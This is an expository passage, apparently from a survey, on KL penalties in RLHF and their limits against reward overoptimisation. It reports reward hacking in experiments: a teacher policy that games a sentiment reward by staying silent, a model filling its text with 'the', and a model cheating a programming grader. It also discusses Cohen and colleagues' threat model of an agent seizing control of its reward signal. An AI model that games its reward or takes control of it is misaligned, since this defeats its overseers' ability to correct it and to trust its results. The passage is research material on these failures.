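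If this holds generally, a developer could get the same true reward by stopping an unpenalised run at the right moment. Stopping earlier would then have kept the run by Ziegler and colleagues from ending in high-scoring nonsense. A penalty is still convenient because training settles at some distance from the reference model instead of continuing to drift, but the developer has to choose β without knowing the distance at which true reward peaks.

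This result comes from one setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, which slowed the drift in the unpenalised runs too. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, provide indirect evidence that the KL penalty improves the result of a full training run. They tested a different penalty, on changes in the size of the signals inside the model's last layer, using GPT-4 to compare answers from Llama3-8B models. On helpfulness prompts, their method won 76% of comparisons against plain PPO and lost 7%. Against PPO with a KL penalty, it won 59% and lost 11%. On harmlessness prompts, it won 78% against plain PPO and 46% against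 PPO with a KL penalty. The KL penalty evidently improved PPO, but stopping plain PPO earlier might have done the same, and the compared models were not matched on KL.

### Later versions of the curve

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula for RL fitted their win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the RL formula, so neither of these two is clearly better.

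Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The gold score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value with PPO, at a KL of about 27 nats, and at 1.27 above with GRPO, at about 39 nats. By then the proxy score had risen by 2.35 with PPO and 2.80 with GRPO, roughly twice as much as the gold score.

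How far a model should move also depends on how much preference data its reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward when M comparisons are available and the model may move K nats from the reference:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, which the proof assumes are normally distributed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit means that a model within 10 nats of the reference can gain at most about 4.5σ, even with a perfect scorer. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and a developer who knows nothing about the other answers can do no better than pick the best of those. The paper recommends letting K grow like ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons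 would justify only 2.3 more nats.

The proof that this ceiling is attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate given the data. Such a proxy is right on average about any answer the model selects, so the true reward levels off once K is too large. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from trained proxies being less accurate than the best possible estimate.

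Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) fitted the best true reward closely (R² = 0.992), but ln M fitted almost as well (0.990). √M (0.803) and M (0.571) fitted much worse. The researchers selected or reweighted answers sampled from the reference model and did not train a policy, so the test does not cover drift caused by training.

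### How a tiny KL can allow an enormous reward

Gao's curves do not show whether a strict enough penalty is always safe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it is not. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the scorer's error. Whether the penalty is safe depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in the reference model's output.

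A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every s > 0. Power laws such as 1/x² are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. It exceeds 10,000 once in 100 million answers. Now raise that probability to 0.001, keeping the relative proportions of the answers above the threshold and of those below it. The KL has two terms:

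0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999 · ln[0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸)] = 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.0105 nats

The change adds at least 10 to the average reward, because one answer in a thousand now scores over 10,000. Under this tail, answers above that threshold average 20,000, so the gain is about 20. With a higher threshold, the model can get the same gain for an even smaller penalty. In the table, the model exceeds the threshold t with probability 10/t.

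| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the reference's probability is 1/t² | KL if it is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0105 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 nats | 10.00 nats |

With the power law, the average reward rises by about 20 in every row while the KL falls towards zero. With the exponential tail, it rises by 10 and the KL stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. For any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL. For a light-tailed reward, a limit on the KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does.

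The result carries over to language models because the finished text determines the reward, and a model can in principle give each text any probability the construction requires. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true utility stays at the reference model's level. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Increasing β does not help, because the sum Z in the formula for the optimum is infinite at every β.

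Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the KL and the reward than to find these low-KL models, so the true utility could also rise. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL target. Once the average reward is large, making the exploits more extreme requires no extra KL, and sacrificing the quality of ordinary answers is more advantageous than making the exploits rarer.

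Light-tailed error is much less harmful if it is independent of V. In the formula for the optimum, exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). With independence, the second factor changes the distribution of X but leaves V distributed as it would be under a perfect scorer with the same β. The error increases the KL divergence without reducing the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V has no upper bound, its average under the optimal model grows without limit as β approaches zero.

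### Testing for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The generated text is the more relevant test because a language model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

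Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that gave this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be

0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

from the reference, for almost no reward. The paper gives the gain as 0.0257, but its printed formula, 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329), yields 0.019. The published figure would be right if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so the formula may have lost a minus sign. Either way, the KL penalty makes this exploit a bad bargain.

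The tests were consistent with light tails, although a search cannot cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward U, which is only indirect evidence of the shape of the error X.

To demonstrate the failure, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B by PPO on an artificial proxy reward. It added a heavy-tailed bonus, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to the score from an ordinary reward model, which they treated as the true utility. The software adjusted β to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the model filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

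### Bounded rewards and dependent errors

A reward with an upper limit cannot have a heavy upper tail, so it rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. Many self-training loops use such rewards, since automatic checkers give 0 or 1 and grader models usually score on a fixed scale. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward to limit its range can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid making a very large loss even larger.

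A bounded scorer, such as a pass-or-fail checker, can still accept wrong answers. With such a checker, the optimal model under the penalty keeps the passing answers in the same proportions as the reference. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes 1% of the time. With a weak penalty, almost all of the trained model's answers pass, and about 95% of them are correct. Now suppose the reference solves a harder problem only once in 10,000 attempts but still gives a wrong answer that passes in 1% of them. Then about 99% of the trained model's passing answers are wrong. The penalty therefore keeps wrong answers rare only where the reference is much more likely to solve the problem than to give a wrong answer that passes.

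The independence assumption is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. In their example, the true utility V has a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes errors only on answers with V between −1 and 1, where the errors have a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range. However high the developer sets the score threshold, the true utility of the selected answers ends up no higher than 1, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality.

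Dependence could also explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation although reward models seem to have light tails. The features a proxy overrates, such as excessive length, may also make answers worse. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RL with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

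### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

Wang and colleagues object more generally to constraining the model's distance from a reference. They argue that such constraints limit how hard training optimises the proxy but do not change what it optimises, and that they also suppress useful improvements. The formula for the optimum supports the first part, since a larger β reduces the advantage the scorer gives a wrong answer but never reverses it.

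They still use KL, as a measure of how far to trust the scorer. For a reference ρ and any λ > 0, the average size of the reward error under π satisfies

average error ≤ (1/λ) · [KL(π‖ρ) + ln E_ρ exp(λ · error)]

They treat the last term as a constant because it depends only on the reference model. This works for light-tailed errors, but for a heavy-tailed error, such as the one Kwa and colleagues constructed, the term is infinite at every λ, so the bound gives no limit.

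Their own method adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the model rarely gives, so that it does not settle on only the answer the proxy scores highest. The bonus grows with the measured KL. The method's gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. BSPO, which discourages answers outside the reward model's training data, reached only 0.96, which fits the complaint that constraints block improvement. However, the experiments did not include PPO or GRPO with an explicit KL penalty, so they do not directly test the argument against the penalty. The researchers also tuned their method using the gold model, which a real developer would not have.

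### Constraints with other guarantees

The exploit with the 1/t² tail adds little to the KL penalty because KL averages the logarithm of π/ρ, and a logarithm grows slowly. Other measures of distance increase much more when the exploit's frequency rises from one answer in 100 million to one in 1,000.

| Measure | Value for the change |
|---|---|
| KL: the average of ln(π/ρ) over π's answers | 0.0105 |
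| Chi-squared divergence: the average of π/ρ over π's answers, minus 1 | 100 |
| Largest value of π/ρ for any answer | 100,000 |

#### Penalising state occupancy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving.

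They propose penalising changes in state occupancy (how often a policy visits each situation), because a penalty on individual actions can be ineffective. For example, a small change in steering at every step can take a car somewhere the base policy never goes. The distinction matters less for a language model writing a single answer, because the KL over whole answers already compares the finished texts. Kwa and colleagues add that measuring occupancy with KL does not remove the weakness they found.

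The definition leads to a guarantee if the chi-squared divergence, χ², replaces KL. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r > 0 be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of that error under a new policy cannot exceed √χ², so

true reward ≥ [proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r

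With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. The guarantee requires finite variance but not independence. It is no longer useful at the KL divergences common in language-model training, because χ² is at least e^KL − 1. At 10 nats, χ² is at least about 22,000, and the proxy would have to rise by at least 89 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement.

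#### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizers (2016), which Gao and colleagues list among earlier proposals against overoptimisation, limit the largest ratio instead. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's answers by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. No answer can then become more than 1/q times as probable as before, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (reference model's expected cost) / q

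The bound holds whatever errors the scorer makes. If q = 0.001, a harmful answer that the reference gives once in 100 million times can have a rate of at most one in 100,000. This quantilizer is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, from the reference, while the model in the heavy-tail example was only 0.0105 nats away and gave its rare answer once in 1,000 times. Best-of-n sampling has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because each of the n draws comes from the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL-penalised optimum also limits how much more likely an answer can become than under the reference, but the limit is a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.05.

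The quantilizer's bound limits harm but does not guarantee any benefit. Kwa and colleagues analyse the same kind of selection and prove that, when the reward error is independent of true utility and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true utility of answers above a score threshold falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises. In their simulations with Student-t and lognormal errors, best-of-n usually performed best at around 100 to 1,000 draws and worse with more. The bound also keeps harm low only if the reference model's own expected harm is low. It weakens if each round's output distribution becomes the reference for the next. With q = 0.1, five rounds allow expected harm to reach 100,000 times that of the original reference model.

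## When the reference model is only an imitation of people

The KL penalty measures distance from ρ, a network that was fitted to human text and only imitates the people who wrote it. Where ρ predicts human behavior wrongly, a trained model can stay close to it and still behave as no person would. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study how far a reward-seeking model can exploit these errors. Their theorem covers any computable reward with a total between 0 and 1, so it does not depend on heavy-tailed reward errors. Their experiment uses an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, and neither the theorem nor the experiment involves a model that grades itself.

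### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Supervised training makes the forward KL, KL(h‖ρ), small, where h is the human distribution and ρ is the imitator. The penalty keeps KL(π‖ρ) small, where π is the trained model. But the developer wants a small KL(π‖h), which measures how far the trained model has moved from the human distribution.

With ordinary distances, the first two would limit the third. If two towns are each within 1 km of a village, they are at most 2 km apart. KL does not satisfy this rule, which is called the triangle inequality.

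Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose people always choose tails, and the imitator chooses heads 1% of the time. Then KL(h‖ρ) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is very close to people by this measure. If the trained model copies the imitator exactly, KL(π‖ρ) is zero, but KL(π‖h) is infinite because the model sometimes chooses heads and people never do. Lowering the imitator's probability of heads can bring KL(h‖ρ) arbitrarily close to zero, but KL(π‖h) stays infinite as long as that probability is above zero.

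The gap is also large when people's probability of heads is tiny but not zero. If people choose heads once in a trillion times and the trained model always chooses heads, the model is 4.6 nats (ln 100) from the imitator and 27.6 nats from the people.

The imitator's 1% can be reasonable. Suppose an observer starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, then sees 98 tails in a row. By Bayes' rule, the observer should give heads a probability of 1/100 on the next toss. An imitator that has seen people act in a situation only a few times, or never, has even less reason to rule anything out.

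### What an ideal imitator must leave possible

The paper's main theorem applies this reasoning to an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could predict the next action. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predicted the human record well then gain weight.

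Now suppose something happens that has never happened before, an event E. The proof runs as follows:

1. For every program in the mixture, the mixture also contains a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens. After that, it predicts that the person will follow a policy that a search has found to earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The copy is longer than the original by Δ bits. These bits describe E, the reward function and a number that sets how much reward the search must reach, plus a fixed amount of code for the search itself.
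3. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Before E, the original and the copy make identical predictions, so no quantity of human data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. Once E happens, all the modified copies predict the reward-seeking policy. Together they hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

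The log-ratio between the policy and the imitator can then never exceed Δ · ln 2. That limit applies to everything the policy does after E, however long it continues. If Δ is 30 bits, the policy can switch to seeking reward for a total of at most 20.8 nats. (The published bound divides Δ by log 2, which is looser than the proof requires.)

The strategy may be intricate, but only the length of the instruction matters, and an instruction to search for whatever earns the most reward is short. A policy could also imitate the reference with no KL penalty until something new happens, then use its whole KL allowance. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that can earn near-maximal reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal. Such an agent could take control after a new event even if none of the people it was trained to imitate ever would.

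#### Why more human data helps so little

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life.

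They prove that this effect is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "the record is now T steps long". Some enormous numbers, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so there is always a new event still to come that is simple to describe. That event may be very far off, though, and the theorem treats the agent's life as one unbroken episode. A chatbot that starts afresh after each answer gets new situations from its users' prompts, not from an ever-growing record.

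Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of Δ small because it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even 125 bytes of code is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, so the theorem does not show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats would fail. It does matter for a weak penalty, such as β = 0.001 with scores from 0 to 1, which permits up to 1,000 nats per answer.

Real networks are not Solomonoff inductors, and the paper names this as the main limitation of its negative result. It argues that Solomonoff induction formalises very careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry developers whose systems become more careful and open-minded. It also cites an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

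Switching to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others, would make things worse. With a limit of 0.01, a policy could give a 1% probability to an act that people never commit, even if the reference copied those people perfectly. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

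### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model by Mistral AI. A policy trained with PPO wrote the teacher's lines. The base version of Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model for the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

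The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also stopped the policy from learning anything. They therefore built a hard KL limit into the network. Before each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use, and the software mixed the network's proposed distribution with Mixtral's so that the KL divergence matched that amount. The budget per episode rose slowly during training to 10 or 20 nats.

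With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student sent empty replies back. An empty student reply counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5. These replies use very few tokens, so the teacher could fit many of them into one episode, and it switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more.

Most of the KL divergence came at the start. A blank reply is unlikely in an ordinary conversation, but once a transcript contains several, Mixtral gives further blank replies a high probability, so continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the teacher to make the change of spacing or guarantee silence every time. It still used nearly all of the 10 nats to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

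GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. In each pair, it usually preferred the one from the less optimised teacher.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against the 10-nat policies | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat policies | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

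The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points on either side. The researchers ran three policies with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

If a policy always shows some behaviour and stays within 10 nats of the reference model, the reference model must show that behaviour at least once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations behind Mixtral has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from the human distribution, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral. This conclusion rests on a judgement about the training data, not a measurement of it.

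They acknowledge that the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal. Silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but it is simple for other reasons. Both Mixtral and the RL training were too weak to produce the full failure that the theorem describes. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, which is that an imitator gives some probability to simple behaviour that people would not show, and that RL can find this behaviour and make it common.

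### Counting the KL per episode

Developers often report KL per token, which hides this kind of failure. If a conversation becomes twice as long under the same total budget, the average KL per token halves, but the conversation does not necessarily look more human. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training their policies further on episodes of 512 tokens. Empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat budget and became more frequent under the 20-nat budget.

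A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the policies with the larger total budget were silent more often. The total matters because a policy uses most of its budget when it switches to a new pattern and very little when it continues that pattern. In a longer answer, more of the tokens continue the pattern, so the average per token is lower.

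The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens at an average of 0.01 nats each has a total of 100 nats, enough for it to commonly give an answer that the reference would give once in 10⁴³ attempts. Many harmless differences in wording can also add up to that total, so a high total shows only that the penalty would have allowed a model to go wrong, not that it has.

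Two later studies found similar limits in ordinary RL on language models. *ARMOR* (2026) trained with a reverse-KL penalty, tracked KL in both directions, and found that the model could collapse onto a few "shortcut" ways of answering. The penalty stayed low as long as the reference already contained those shortcuts, but forward KL rose and performance fell because the model had dropped other, more general lines of reasoning. The reference in these runs was the best model so far rather than the original one.

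*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Without regularisation, the model cheated in 49.8% of cases under one of the test prompts. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by limiting change in general, including useful change. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt.

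### An imitator that asks for help

One remedy for an imitator that gives too much probability to things people never do is to make it deliberately underestimate the probability of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It weights many candidate models of a person by how well they have predicted that person's actions, and retains each candidate whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any retained candidate gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the person chooses the action instead.

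| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | |
| Candidate 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the person behaves like candidate 2 and never takes action C, the imitator never takes it either, even though candidate 1 gives it a nonzero probability.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference in the KL penalty. As long as the true model of the person is among those retained, the imitator's probability for every action is no higher than the person's own. The reference's probabilities are in the denominator of the KL divergence, so KL(π‖ρ) is at least as large as KL(π‖h). A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, which the ordinary imitator does not guarantee. The chance that the true model ever drops out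 is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight.

#### How often it has to ask

The imitator should ask for help less often as it learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over infinitely many steps, is finite. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever quit.

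The proven bound is much weaker than this result. If all 531,441 candidates start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the true sum in the simulation cannot have been much above 487. Most of the gap comes from the bound's cubic dependence on 1/α, and the paper leaves open whether a better bound exists.

#### Why nobody has built it for a language model

The method needs the true model of the person to be among the candidates, and for real people no list of candidates is likely to contain it. Someone must also choose α without knowing w. Even with good choices, computing the weights of all possible programs is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate them is an open question. Training several language models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this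 where catastrophe is possible, because all the models in a small group may miss the same possibility.

The candidates may also disagree so much, in the extreme case, that this reference gives every action zero probability. Every policy is then infinitely far from the reference. The policy must therefore be able to decline to act, and someone must be available to answer when it does.

Even a perfect version of this method would limit what a system can achieve. Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could restrict superhuman ability, and they aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". In a thread on the web forum LessWrong titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if past rewards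 are evidence about rewards in a new situation, past behaviour is probably evidence about normal behaviour there too. The first answered that rewards extend further, because one can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if some of the steps towards it are unlike anything a person would do. The disagreement depends on how much of a capable system's value comes from unfamiliar methods, which the paper does not settle.

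#### Pessimism about rewards instead of actions

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement that the agent resemble a person at nearly every step. Their agent maximises reward freely, but it initially believes that rewards could be as low as −L, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. Familiar situations have always given high rewards, so it learns not to expect disaster there. After an unprecedented event, it cannot rule out that the reward will stay at −L from then on. This kind of open-mindedness makes the agent cautious here, whereas in Theorem 1 of the earlier paper a reward-seeker could exploit it.

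If the agent assigns that disaster probability p, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1) · p. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand brings the value down to −1 or lower. At that point, a trusted mentor (a human operator or another policy) takes over. Mentors also take occasional random turns so the agent learns what they know.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match its best mentor at almost all steps and that, for a large enough L, it never causes a simple type of event before a mentor does. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. Like its predecessor, the agent is not computable. It also treats good and bad novelties alike, so it could not reach a superhuman result that its mentors never reach. The agent might also build a successor without the restriction.

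To decide when an agent can act alone, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action a mentor has called safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Their method therefore depends on a good measure of similarity instead of a complete list of candidate models.

### References that are too sure of themselves

A reference can also make the opposite error and rule out too much in situations its training data did not cover. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* studied this in simulated robots, whose reference is a network fitted to expert movements. For each situation, the network predicts an average action and a spread around it. Ordinary training fits the network to the demonstrations but does nothing to keep the spread wide elsewhere. On a task in which a robot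 hand opens a door, the predicted spread fell to nearly zero away from the demonstrations, even though the network had the least data there.

For bell-curve policies, the KL penalty contains the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ is the trained policy's average action, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the reference's average and spread. Halving σ₀ makes this term four times as large. The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the reference in places where its average action is least reliable.

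The usual ways of measuring a network's uncertainty did not solve the problem. The researchers gave several references the same average actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time, and changed only how they computed the spread of actions. When the spread came from a group of networks, or from randomly switching off parts of one network, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, even though these references had a minimum spread. With a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, success reached nearly 100%. On a running task, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian process raised the time per training epoch from 12 to about 47 seconds.

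The two lines of research lead to opposite recommendations for unfamiliar situations. The Gaussian process is uncertain there, so the KL penalty weakens and the policy can explore. Cohen and colleagues show that a reward-seeker can exploit this freedom. The recommendations differ because a simulated hand can fail thousands of times without harm, and it is rewarded for opening the door, which is what its designers want. The same freedom is dangerous when failures are permanent or the reward is faulty.

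A language model fitted to human text could give a reply too much or too little probability, depending on the prompt. It might give too much to a blank reply and too little to a correct but unusual proof. A single penalty weight β cannot correct both errors, because raising it makes the proof harder to learn and lowering it weakens the penalty on blank replies.

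## Updating, loosening or dropping the reference model

A frozen reference model limits how far training can move a model, however many rounds it lasts. This also limits improvement, because eventually the penalty for moving further outweighs the gain in reward. Developers relax the limit by periodically replacing the reference with the current model, letting the reference slowly follow the model, or shrinking the penalty weight β, sometimes to zero. Most of the evidence comes from RL with learned reward models or automatic checkers, but one method, On-Policy Self-Training, is a true self-training loop in which the model writes its own problems and checks its own answers.

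### What repeated resets add up to

A reference reset replaces ρ with the model that training has just produced. At its optimum, one round multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the total to 1. If the next round takes that optimum, π₁, as its reference, the result is

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp[r(y)/β] ∝ ρ(y) · exp[2r(y)/β]

where ∝ means "equal apart from the rescaling". This is the optimum of a single round at β/2. Every further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so n rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/n. If β differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up, so a round at 1 followed by a round at 0.5 equals one round at 1/3.

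In the earlier example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Three rounds at β = 1 give the following optima.

| Round | Equivalent single β | A | B | C | KL from the previous round's model (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 2.37 |
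| 3 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 2.89 |

The three steps add up to 1.25 nats, less than half the final KL from the original model. This is possible because KL does not obey the triangle inequality. A developer who logs only the KL from the latest reference would see it fall towards zero while the model gets closer to always answering C, which is 3.00 nats from the original and the farthest it can go.

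Resets also let the model drift further from the original reference. With scores between 0 and R, a frozen reference limits this drift to R/β nats per answer, while n rounds with resets allow up to n · R/β. For example, at β = 0.05 with scores from 0 to 1, ten rounds with resets raise the limit from 20 nats to 200.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) studies the same recursion with the model's responses sorted into classes. Each round multiplies the odds of the best class against the runner-up by a factor that is exponential in the gap between their rewards divided by β. In the three-answer example, the gap between C and B is 2, so the factor is e², about 7.4. C is 1.5 times as likely as B after the first round, 11 times after the second and 81 times after the third. A class that the original reference never produces still has zero probability after every round.

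*Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives that, with a pass-or-fail checker, one round multiplies the odds of a passing answer by e^(1/β), whichever model serves as the reference. A model that passes 20% of the time would therefore reach 40%, 65% and 83% over three rounds at β = 1 with resets. As in a single round, the passing answers, including any wrong ones the checker accepts, keep the proportions they had in the original reference. In theory, resets therefore increase the pressure toward higher scores without changing how the model chooses between answers with equal scores.

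The main drawback of resetting the reference model is that it can preserve errors from training, which never reaches the optimum exactly. For example, sampling noise can push a model towards one of two equally good answers. The penalty keeps pulling the model back if the reference is frozen, but after a reset the reference shares the accidental preference, so the penalty discourages the model from undoing it.

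### Measured gains from resets

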